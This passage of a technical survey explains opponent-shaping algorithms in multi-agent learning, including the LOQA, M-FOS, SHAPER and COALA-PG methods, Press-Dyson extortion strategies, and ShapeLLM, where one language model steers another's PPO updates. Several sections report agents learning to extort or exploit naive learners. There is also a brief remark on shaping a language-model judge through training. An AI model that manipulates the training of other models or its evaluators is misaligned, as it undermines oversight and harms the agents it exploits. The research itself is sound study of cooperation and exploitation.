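COLA does have advantages at high look-ahead rates, where LOLA and SOS often fail to settle. In the ultimatum game, it was the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split at a high look-ahead rate. The evidence is less clear from Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is a catastrophe for both. The tangent approximation of LOLA crashed, as did SOS, while COLA swerved. But exact LOLA also swerved, even though it is built on the same false assumption about its opponent,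 so the crashes may have come from the approximation rather than the assumption.

COLA needs the opponent's true loss function and parameters, and Willi and colleagues tested it only in small two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma it reached nearly the best total payoff with a noisy version of tit-for-tat, but a noticeable mismatch remained after training. The equations can also have more than one solution. At η = 0.1 the tandem game has a second linear solution, under which the riders swing further and further from rest. Agents that learned their updates separately could pick different solutions and mispredict each other, although in practice repeated training runs found similar ones.

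### POLA: steps measured in behaviour

Neither SOS nor COLA removes LOLA's sensitivity to how a policy is encoded. Zhao and colleagues gave two networks different weights that produced identical behaviour, and after a single LOLA update the two behaved very differently.

A gradient step causes this because it measures distance in parameters. A small change to some weights can alter behaviour a great deal, while a large change to others does nothing. Zhao and colleagues' method, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures distance in behaviour instead. The agent looks for the new policy π₁′ that minimises

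L₁(π₁′, π₂′) + β × (how far π₁′ departs from the current π₁)

where π₂′ is the opponent's reply. POLA assumes that the opponent finds this reply by solving the same kind of problem for its own loss, with π₁′ held fixed. The penalty compares the probabilities that the old and new policies give to each action. Since only policies appear in the problem, two networks that behave alike get updates that behave alike, provided that each minimisation has a single answer.

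Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a neural network, so practical versions approximate the solution with many small gradient steps, which makes the invariance approximate too. The results still improved a good deal. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a recurrent network that could remember the whole history of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA agents often learned permanent defection, while POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against an opponent that always defects. In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the best cooperative score.

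The change matters most when an agent has to fit a model to its opponent's moves, because the update should no longer depend on how that model is parameterized. POLA agents with fitted models did about as well in the prisoner's dilemma as those with direct access to the opponent's policy, and slightly worse in the Coin Game. But each update usually takes many simulated games, and POLA has more settings to tune. It also assumes that the opponent doesn't shape back, so it doesn't fix the arrogance seen in the tandem game.

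### LOQA: shaping what the opponent's actions are worth

All these methods simulate the opponent's learning in some form, which takes a lot of computation when the opponent is a large network. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the opponent picks action b with a probability proportional to exp(Q₂(b)), where Q₂(b) is the return the opponent can expect after taking b in the current situation. The opponent is therefore more likely to choose actions that are worth more to it.

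The shaper's policy affects these values. Suppose cooperating and defecting are worth the same to the opponent, so it picks each half the time. If the shaper then punishes defection, making it worth one point less, the assumed probability of cooperation rises from 50% to 73%. LOQA differentiates through this dependence and adds the result to an ordinary policy gradient. The calculation requires neither a guessed look-ahead rate nor the opponent's parameters.

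In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 against each other, where unconditional cooperators get 0.35, and lost only 0.05 against an opponent that always defects. Training took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight for POLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, once both agents cooperated all the time, they had no defections left to learn from, and further training made them less likely to retaliate.

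The shaper still needs the opponent's rewards and either the opponent's real value function or an estimate of it. It also has to compare the chosen action with every alternative, which works for a short list of moves but is intractable for continuous actions, such as the size of a bid.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA until only a change to the training signal was left. Policy-gradient methods usually weight each action by its advantage, the amount by which the expected return after that action exceeds the average in that situation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future. Write A¹ₜ and A²ₜ for the two agents' advantages at time t. Agent 1 replaces its own advantage with

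A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far, giving more weight to recent steps. The extra term favours actions that benefit the opponent if the interaction has gone well, and actions that hurt the opponent if it has gone badly.

Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and there was one earlier round, in which agent 1 did 2 points better than average. The bracket is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Agent 1 now takes a generous action, with an advantage of −1 for itself and +1 for its opponent. An ordinary learner would become less likely to repeat the action. The modified advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 1 = 0.62, so agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat it. If agent 1 had done 2 points worse than average in the earlier round, the modified advantage would be −2.62, and the action's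 probability would fall more than it would for an ordinary learner.

This builds reciprocity into the update, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. The formula fits easily into PPO and handles continuous actions and more than two agents. In a game where seven agents harvest apples that stop regrowing if picked too heavily, the best of ten trained agents scored 1.63, against 0.94 for the best alternative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the method, partly because it scales well, to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit.

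Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update also multiplies the agents' advantages together, provided that the gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities are all perpendicular to one another. No ordinary policy can meet this condition exactly, because its probabilities must sum to one, which forces those gradients, weighted by the probabilities, to sum to zero. The theorem is therefore better read as showing a resemblance rather than an exact equivalence.

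They also prove that the method preserves Nash equilibria, because every action played at an equilibrium has an advantage of zero. That holds when each player always makes the same move. But the proof treats each agent's advantage as depending only on its own action, while the formula uses advantages that depend on both agents' actions. In an equilibrium where players randomise, agent 1 may be indifferent between two moves that matter a great deal to agent 2. The extra term may not be zero there, so the proof doesn't cover these equilibria.

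If the method does stay at equilibria such as mutual defection, its success at finding cooperation needs another explanation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a simulated investment market in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, and they trace part of this success to an estimation error. Agents estimate their average return with a second network, and early in training this estimate lags behind their improving play. Most moments then look better than average, so the bracket is positive on the whole and the formula rewards helping others. With perfect estimates this bias would disappear. Some of the cooperation therefore comes from a general push towards generosity early in training rather than from steering the opponent.

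The results also depend on the strength β. In the harvesting game, a low value mostly produced greedy agents, and a middle value produced agents that guarded their own bushes. A high value produced the most restrained agents, but greedy opponents could exploit them. The formula gives no way to tell in advance which value is right.

### What each method still assumes

Agents trained with LOQA and Advantage Alignment learned largely by playing copies of themselves, and their developers then tested the frozen agents against other frozen agents. These tests show that the methods produce policies that reciprocate, but they don't measure how much such an agent could influence a different learner that is still training.

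Every method also uses the opponent's payoffs. In a bargaining game, Duque and colleagues made each side's valuations public, because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

| Method | Assumption about the opponent | Information needed besides its payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Takes one naive gradient step | Parameters, or a fitted model, and step size |
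| SOS | As for LOLA | All agents' parameters and gradients |
| COLA | Shapes back with the matching update | Parameters and look-ahead rate |
| POLA | Improves its own payoff while limiting changes in its behaviour | Policy, or a model fitted to its moves |
| LOQA | Prefers actions in proportion to exp(value) | Value function, or an estimate |
| Advantage Alignment | As for LOQA, with sensitivity β | Estimated advantages |

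## How can an agent learn to shape others without knowing how they learn?

The methods described so far each assume something about how the opponent learns or chooses its actions. With enough practice, a shaper can learn without such assumptions. It plays through the training of one opponent after another and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earned it the most reward over an opponent's entire training. This approach is called meta-learned shaping because the shaper learns how to influence another learner.

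### A longer horizon

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up an agent's reward over one episode. The opponent usually updates between episodes, so if the agent influences that update, the benefit comes too late to count. A meta-learned shaper adds up its reward over a trial, a run of many episodes during which the opponent updates repeatedly:

J = V₁(θ₁¹, θ₂¹) + V₁(θ₁², θ₂²) + … + V₁(θ₁ᴱ, θ₂ᴱ)

The superscripts are episode numbers, and the opponent's learning rule turns θ₂¹ into θ₂², and so on. If an action the shaper takes in episode 3 makes the opponent more generous from episode 4 onwards, the extra reward is part of J, so training reinforces that action. The shaper needs only the reward totals to learn this way, so it doesn't have to differentiate the opponent's update.

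The matching game from earlier shows how much the horizon matters. Agent 1 chooses x and agent 2 chooses y. Agent 1's payoff is −x²/2 + y, and agent 2 only wants to match x. Let agent 2 be a slow learner that starts at y = 0 and closes a tenth of the gap between y and x after each episode. If agent 1 has to hold x fixed for the whole trial, its best choice depends on the trial's length:

| Episodes in the trial | Best fixed x | Agent 1's average payoff |
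|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.405 |

With one episode, agent 1 does what a naive learner would do, but with 100 episodes it chooses x = 0.9 and by the end earns about 0.495 an episode, close to its Stackelberg value of 0.5. A LOLA agent that knew agent 2's learning rate exactly would settle at 0.095. Agent 1 can find x = 0.9 by trying different values and comparing the totals, without even knowing that agent 2 learns.

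If agent 1 can change x during the trial, its average rises from 0.405 to 0.426. It does best by keeping x near 1 for most of the trial and then letting it fall to 0 by the last episode, when no later episodes remain in which a higher y could make up for what agent 1 loses by keeping x high. A shaper therefore has less reason to give up immediate reward to influence its opponent as the trial nears its end.

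### Model-Free Opponent Shaping

Lu and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping or M-FOS. It treats the opponent's training as a game of its own, the meta-game, in which each move lasts a whole episode. The meta-state consists of the parameters that all the agents used in the last episode. The meta-action is the policy that the shaper will use in the next one, and the reward is the shaper's return from that episode. Training has an inner and an outer loop:

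```
create the shaper's network
repeat:                                  # outer loop, one trial per pass
    start a fresh opponent, and a random policy for the shaper
    total = 0
    for each episode in the trial:       # inner loop
        play the episode with both current policies
        total = total + the shaper's return
        the opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule
        the shaper's network chooses the shaper's next policy
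    adjust the shaper's network to make total larger
```

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each policy is five probabilities, so the shaper's network takes in ten numbers and puts out five. A trial lasted 100 opponent updates. For the last line of the loop, Lu and colleagues tried both PPO and a genetic algorithm, and their main results give the better of the two for each opponent. The separate results are more informative. Each cell gives the shaper's average reward and then the opponent's:

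| Opponent | M-FOS with PPO | M-FOS with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |

With the genetic algorithm, M-FOS scored above −1, the score for mutual cooperation, against both opponents. With PPO, it did so only against the naive learner, but by a wider margin. LOLA scored −1.30 against the naive learner, even though it had a perfect model of that learner's next step.

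The naive learner scored less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, which made the learner's own policy oscillate. This works because the learner takes many updates to reach its best reply. Lu and colleagues checked this by training M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and computes a near-best reply before playing. M-FOS still extorted that opponent, but scored −0.71 instead of −0.51. The difference is roughly what M-FOS gains from the naive learner's slowness.

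Matching pennies isolates this effect. The game is zero-sum and its Stackelberg value is 0, so no fixed commitment can beat an opponent that plays a best response. M-FOS nevertheless won 0.20 a round from a naive learner by changing its strategy each time the learner had adapted. LOLA drifted towards the equilibrium and won almost nothing.

In Chicken, M-FOS lost to LOLA, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. M-FOS started each trial from a random policy, and LOLA began driving straight after a single update, which left M-FOS to swerve. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, M-FOS won, scoring 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5. A long horizon is therefore not enough to win a game that rewards whoever commits first.

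M-FOS needs no model of the opponent's learning rule, but in these small games it takes the opponent's exact policy as input. This becomes impractical when the policy is a neural network, so for the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues split the shaper into two networks. One processes the last episode's games and outputs a short list of numbers, which the other takes as an extra input while it plays.

### SHAPER: one memory for the whole trial

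Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, showed that a shaper needs only one network. They distinguish between history and context, both of which a shaper has to remember. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which a shaper needs to know to answer a defection with a defection. Context is what happened in the earlier episodes of the trial, which a shaper uses to tell how the opponent is changing.

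A recurrent neural network updates an internal memory at every step, and how far back that memory reaches depends on when the developer clears it. Khan and colleagues' method, SHAPER, clears it only at the end of a trial, which spans many episodes. The memory can therefore hold both the opponent's last move and how its play has shifted over the past fifty episodes. The network's weights stay fixed during a trial, so a trained SHAPER agent adapts to a new learner only by updating its memory.

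Khan and colleagues trained it with an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the weights towards the copies that earned most over a trial. They compared it with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, a simpler shaper that has no memory and changes its policy only between trials. The opponents were naive learners, and each cell gives the shaper's reward per round and then the learner's:

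| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |

The Good Shepherd can't win at matching pennies, because the learner can exploit any fixed pattern in its play. SHAPER's results are close to the best these games allow. But Khan and colleagues also tuned the opponent's learning rate and discount factor, and in the prisoner's dilemma they chose a learning rate of 1, the highest they tried. The results are therefore for learners with particular settings, and a more cautious learner might lose less.

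Two further tests separate the kinds of memory. In the first, the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER changed its play to exploit the fixed policy and earned −0.8, while a shaper without context carried on as before and earned −1.25. So a shaper with context can respond when an opponent stops learning, from the opponent's behaviour alone. In the second test, Khan and colleagues cleared SHAPER's memory after every episode of matching pennies. Its winnings fell from 0.5 to 0 when episodes lasted two rounds but stayed at 0.5 when they lasted 100, because a long episode gives SHAPER enough evidence to work out the opponent's current policy from scratch.

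The hardest test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. Two agents with a limited view collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when they meet, the coins each one holds set its probability of cooperating. Two naive learners trained together scored 5.56 each per episode. SHAPER scored 22.44 and its opponent 21.49, while M-FOS scored 15.49 and its opponent 23.88. SHAPER shaped the learner it faced by controlling what that learner experienced. In the first 20 or so episodes, SHAPER picked up nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, which left mostly "cooperate" coins for the learner. The learner earned some reward with those coins and so learned to prefer them.

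Garcia Segura and colleagues build their language-model version, ShapeLLM, on the same distinction between history and context.

### What was wrong with the Coin Game

Khan and colleagues also found that the Coin Game, the hardest test for LOLA, POLA and M-FOS, is a poor test of shaping. The Good Shepherd, which can't remember what the learner did, scored 5.44 an episode there against a naive learner, compared with 4.63 for SHAPER. It doesn't need memory because past moves can often be inferred from the current board. For example, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, the agents have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, and a new one has appeared on top of them. One of them must have been going for a coin of the other's colour, and the other can punish that.

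The other problem is that each trial starts with a beginner. Late in its training, a shaper moves around the grid well enough to take every coin before the new learner reaches one. The learner then gets too little reward to learn anything, so the shaper's high score doesn't come from shaping. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by centring each agent's view of the grid on that agent, which helped beginners learn. They also recommend checking that a new learner can make progress against a competent opponent that isn't trying to shape it.

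The same doubt applies to M-FOS, which beat a PPO learner in the Coin Game by 44.26 to −24.62. But the PPO learner became more likely to pick up its own coins over the trial, so at least part of the result looks like real steering.

### When the opponent learns from many games at once

Because a single game is too noisy, reinforcement learners usually play a batch of B games in parallel and make one update based on all of them. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that batching changes the value of a single action to a shaper, and that earlier policy-gradient methods got this value wrong.

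Suppose a shaper plays 16 parallel games against one learner, and defecting once gains it 1 point in that game. Suppose also that if it defected once in every game, the learner would become less cooperative and the shaper would lose 3 points per game over the rest of the trial. Defecting in only one game changes the learner about a sixteenth as much, but the changed learner plays in all 16 games, so the shaper later loses 16 × 3/16 = 3 points in total. Training should discourage this defection, since the shaper gains 1 point and loses 3.

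M-FOS, as Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed it from its public code, counts the whole point gained in the current episode but averages the later loss over the games. It therefore values the defection at 1 − 3/16 = +0.81 and reinforces it. A method that looks at each game separately makes the same mistake, because it counts only one game's share of the loss. In both cases the shaping signal is too weak by a factor of B, so it gets lost when the opponent uses large batches.

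The corrected method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), multiplies the gradient for each action by

(1/B) × (reward still to come in this episode of this game + reward in all later episodes of all B games)

In the example this is (1 − 3)/16 = −0.125, which has the right sign. COALA-PG then sums these contributions over the parallel games instead of averaging them, so the signal doesn't vanish as B grows. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many trials is the true gradient of the trial's return.

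The bias doesn't affect M-FOS's results in the prisoner's dilemma, where Lu and colleagues calculated returns exactly. It may explain why M-FOS scored 15.49 with an evolution strategy but only 7.42 with reinforcement learning when Khan and colleagues tested it in the grid version. An evolution strategy scores whole trials, so it doesn't have to divide the credit among individual actions.

Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG on a prisoner's dilemma with 20 episodes of 10 rounds in each trial. Against naive learners, an agent trained with COALA-PG held back from defecting early on and exploited the learners' cooperation towards the end, the same pattern as the best plan in the matching game. An agent trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less. The researchers then trained groups of shapers, each of which played naive learners three quarters of the time and other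 shapers the rest. COALA-PG agents came to cooperate with one another, while M-FOS agents ended up defecting.

The larger test was CleanUp-lite, a two-player game adapted from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. Apples in an orchard grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and they stop growing once the river holds three patches of dirt. Picking an apple earns a point and cleaning earns nothing, so each agent earns more if the other does the cleaning. An agent can also zap the other, which freezes it for five steps.

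COALA-PG agents earned more in this game than agents trained with the other methods. Naive learners that played with them zapped less and did more of the cleaning. Although exploited, these learners earned more than naive learners paired with other shapers, because the river stayed cleaner and more apples grew. COALA-PG agents that trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly with one another.

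In the mixed-group experiment, each trial lasted only five episodes. Meulemans and colleagues started each naive learner as a copy of a current shaper because a beginner would have learned too slowly. The result therefore concerns small changes to an already competent agent.

### What the practice costs

LOLA needs a formula for the opponent's learning. A meta-learned shaper instead needs a supply of opponents that its developer can restart, because every trial uses up one training run. The published settings imply very large numbers of them:

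| Shaper and game | Opponent training runs | Episodes in each |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG, prisoner's dilemma | 384,000 | 20 |
| COALA-PG, CleanUp-lite | 1.5 million | 100 |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | 5 million | 100 |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 1 million | 500 |

These figures are for training against naive learners only. Training on this scale is feasible because the opponents are tiny, but each run of SHAPER on the grid game still took about five days on eight GPUs. If the opponent were a language model acting as a judge, each of these training runs would be a round of fine-tuning. Deliberate training on this scale would then be infeasible, though ordinary training can sometimes lengthen the horizon by accident.

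Theoretical results for large games are also discouraging. Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, studied a simplified M-FOS that divides the possible policies into a finite grid and keeps a table of what it has learned about each cell. They proved an upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal shaper, up to a constant error from the grid. The bound grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the underlying game and with the number of agents. Experiments in matching pennies showed the same kind of growth.

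The exponent comes from counting the entries in a table. If each of the five probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma can take ten values, a player has 10⁵ possible policies and a pair of players has 10¹⁰ combinations. For each combination, the shaper can choose among 10⁵ next policies, so the table would need 10¹⁵ entries. This bound applies to a method that learns about every entry separately. Neural networks need much less data because they generalise from one policy to similar ones. M-FOS did well in the prisoner's dilemma with far fewer than 10¹⁵ trials, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for the neural versions.

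### New opponents and new games

A shaper that learned by practice may also do well only against the kind of opponent it practised on. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, rebuilt many of these methods and entered them in tournaments. In their version of Chicken, two drivers who swerve get 3 points each, and two who crash get nothing. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, which swerve. Each earned about 3.9 points a round against a naive learner by driving straight. Against each other they crashed nearly every time and earned 0.06 and 0.26. M-FOS came last of the seven entrants and SHAPER fifth, while a naive learner came second.

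A shaper can struggle even against a naive learner if it differs from those the shaper trained with. Lee and colleagues' reconstruction of COALA-PG exploited the learners from its own training setting. In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, it played a naive learner with a different update rule and match length, and earned 2.02 a round to the learner's 1.93, whereas M-FOS earned 3.88 a round against the same learner.

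When the methods were rebuilt, some published results were reproduced more closely than others. M-FOS's score against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma almost exactly matched the published one. SHAPER fell slightly short of the target Lee and colleagues had set. COALA-PG, which has no public code, again exploited naive learners but did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups, so the cooperation result needs confirmation. Some of the methods that work without trials did worse. LOQA reproduced its prisoner's dilemma result in one of three runs with its published settings, and Advantage Alignment did so in none of six.

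Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, is designed to make the shaping skill more transferable. Its outer loop produces a learning rule that updates the agent's policy after each match, using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds by the end, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy throughout, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS kept changing its policy.

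The rule that DUOS had learned in the prisoner's dilemma came third in Chicken without retraining, ahead of M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained on Chicken. A DUOS rule trained on Chicken did better, scoring 2.11 in a tournament where the transferred rule scored 1.81. DUOS needed a different form of rule for the Coin Game, and training there produced an ordinary reinforcement learner that did no shaping.

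## Does shaping exploit the other agent or lead to cooperation?

Shaping can lead to exploitation or cooperation, depending on what the shaper is rewarded for and whether the other agent can resist. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS mostly defected against learners it had taught to cooperate, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. The simplest case to analyse is a shaper that exploits a learner without changing its own strategy.

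### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in a long repeated game can fix the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. In their version of the game, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An extortioner with factor 3 plays so that its average score always exceeds 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does.

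The strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round:

| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Probability of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
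| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares the extortioner's next probability of cooperating with what it just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes average out to zero, because a rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column is 26 times the third in every row, so it averages zero as well. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times its opponent's, even if the opponent remembers the whole game or changes its strategy every round. (Press and Dyson's own proof uses a determinant that the strategy sets to zero, which is why they call such strategies "zero-determinant".)

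Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The opponent averages 21/11, about 1.91, and the extortioner 41/11, about 3.73. Against an opponent that always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating for good, and both average 1. Full cooperation is therefore the opponent's best reply. The opponent averages more than it would under mutual defection, but much less than the 3 it would average if both players always cooperated.

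As the extortion factor grows, the extortioner's best possible score approaches 13/3, about 4.33, while the opponent's score falls towards 1, where the opponent no longer gains anything by cooperating. A factor of 1 allows tit-for-tat, which gives both players the same score.

### Why a naive learner gives in

Against this extortioner, every improvement in a naive learner's score is worth three times as much to the extortioner.

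Suppose the learner always defects, except that it cooperates once. It loses 1 point in that round. In the next round the extortioner cooperates with probability 7/26, which gives the learner 5 points instead of 1. Each time the extortioner cooperates, it has an even chance of cooperating again in the following round. On average the learner gains about 2.15 points for the 1 it lost, so its gradient points towards cooperating more.

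Press and Dyson's simulations suggest that a learner that keeps raising its own score against an extortioner usually ends up cooperating fully, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. They ran learners against an extortioner with factor 5 and varied which parts of the strategy each learner could change most easily. All of the learners ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 points a round while the extortioner earned 3.94.

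An opponent that understands it is being extorted can also refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, until the extortioner offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. *Outlearning extortioners* makes the related case that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. Refusal only makes sense if the extortioner is paying attention and can change its strategy. Against a program that never changes, holding out just loses points, and people seem to act accordingly. In the laboratory games between people and computer programs described in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion beat a more generous strategy when the sessions were long and people knew that they were playing a computer.

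Press and Dyson also found strategies that fix the opponent's score at any chosen value between 1 and 3. With cooperation probabilities of 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, in the order of the table, a player keeps its opponent's average score at 2 whatever the opponent does. By moving slowly between such strategies, a player could reward a learner for any property of its recent moves, which would draw the learner towards that property. The player could use this control to teach the learner to cooperate fairly or to accept a bad deal.

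### What happens when two extortioners meet

Two fixed extortioners end up in mutual defection, because each one's surplus would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. This may be partly why extortion does badly in evolving populations, where extortionate strategies are unstable according to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*.

If the two extortioners can learn, however, they don't have to stay in mutual defection. If both use the factor-3 strategy and one cooperates once, it loses a point immediately, but the players then react to each other for a while before they fall back into defection. Over the whole episode, the player that cooperated gains 3.25 points on average, and the other gains 9.75. Each player's ordinary gradient, without any shaping term, therefore favours more cooperation, because extortion is designed to make cooperation profitable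 for the other player.

Meulemans and colleagues built their account of how shapers come to cooperate on this effect. It has three steps, which they tested in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients:

1. **A shaper that trains against naive learners learns to extort them.** This happened even when the shaper started from permanent defection. Over 64 runs, Press and Dyson's formula fitted the learned strategies far better than it fitted random ones.
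2. **Two extortioners that train against each other become cooperative.** The researchers took shapers that had learned extortion from naive learners, paired them up and let them continue learning.
3. **A mixed population supplies both pressures.** Naive learners give shapers a reason to leave defection and learn extortion. Other shapers then give them a reason to move from extortion to cooperation.

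The third step is needed because agents don't start out as extortioners. Groups made up only of shapers stayed in mutual defection because no agent could watch another learn, so none discovered that rewarding cooperation produces more of it. With naive learners in the group, permanent defection is no longer an equilibrium. Strict tit-for-tat isn't one either, because a slightly different strategy shapes naive learners faster. The resulting strategies still cooperated fully with each other.

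These exact calculations are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the COALA-PG experiments with neural networks. Lee and colleagues did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups that those experiments reported.

The same account explains when LOLA agents cooperate. If a LOLA agent looks only a few steps ahead, its simulated copy of the opponent still resembles the real one, which may itself be an extortioner, so the agent is under both pressures. If it looks 20 steps ahead, the copy has changed so much that only the incentive to extort remains. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated with few look-ahead steps and scored badly with many. When the researchers fixed the strategy of one of the many-step agents and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner gave in to extortion, so the agents had not simply gone back to defecting. Mixing some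 of the ordinary gradient back into the update improved the pairs' scores.

So a shaper that models its opponent's learning further into the future may become a worse partner, at least when its opponent does the same.

### Agents that adapt within a game

Weis and colleagues showed that one agent can be both a fast naive learner and a slower shaper, though the mechanism seems to need a separate agent for each role. Other agents can extort such an agent through how it adapts within a game, and it can learn to extort them through its own weight updates.

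In one experiment, small recurrent networks were trained on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with random probabilities of cooperating. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. Over 10 random seeds, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, both with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, A2C, and with a new method that plans ahead using a learned model of the game.

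Weis and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. The agents ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the random fixed policies, and also when they kept those policies but told each agent at the start what it was playing against. Weis and colleagues argue that in both cases the agents no longer needed to learn how to adapt during a game, so other agents had nothing to extort and there was no pressure towards cooperation.

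The results of both ablations could also have another explanation, because each change prevents an agent from mistaking a learning opponent for a fixed one that returns cooperation. An agent that knows it is facing a learner can treat that as a separate game, in which naive learners usually end up defecting. The ablations therefore show that uncertainty about the opponent matters, but they are weaker evidence that extortion is the reason.

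The better evidence comes from training in stages. After one agent had learned to extort a frozen adaptive agent, the researchers paired two such extortioners and trained them further. With the planning method, the pairs moved to cooperation, both within a game and from one game to the next. With A2C, they started to cooperate, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The A2C extortioner had also taken more from its victim, about 1.25 points a round compared with about 0.9 for the planning extortioner (mutual cooperation yields 1). The agents that exploited more therefore cooperated less reliably, though one comparison between two algorithms can't establish a general rule.

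Weis and colleagues see this as a promising route to cooperation between large models, which already adapt in context and train on varied data. However, their own networks were small, with 128 hidden units, and played only one game.

### One language model shaping another

Garcia Segura and colleagues used ShapeLLM to test whether one language model could shape another's weight updates. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and each trained a small set of added weights. A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, played in five parallel games. The learner updated by PPO after every episode, while the shaper updated only at the end of the trial.

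The learner's prompt contained the rules, the payoffs and both players' last moves. The shaper's prompt also had a running count of each outcome in the trial, so the shaper could notice changes in the learner's behaviour. Each player answered with a single token that named its move.

Four of the five games were matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt, and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The fifth was the same prisoner's dilemma, except that the shaper got 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. In Stag Hunt, players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0.

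After training, each pair played 100 games. The scores for shapers and learners are averages over five random seeds. The last column, worked out from the payoffs, gives the highest average that a learner could guarantee itself whatever its opponent did:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner | Learner's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
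| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |

The last two rows show that ShapeLLM isn't inherently exploitative. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. In the final game, the learner had the same temptation to defect as in the first, yet it learned to cooperate. The rules of the two games differed only in the shaper's payoff, and this was enough to change the result from near-total exploitation to mutual cooperation.

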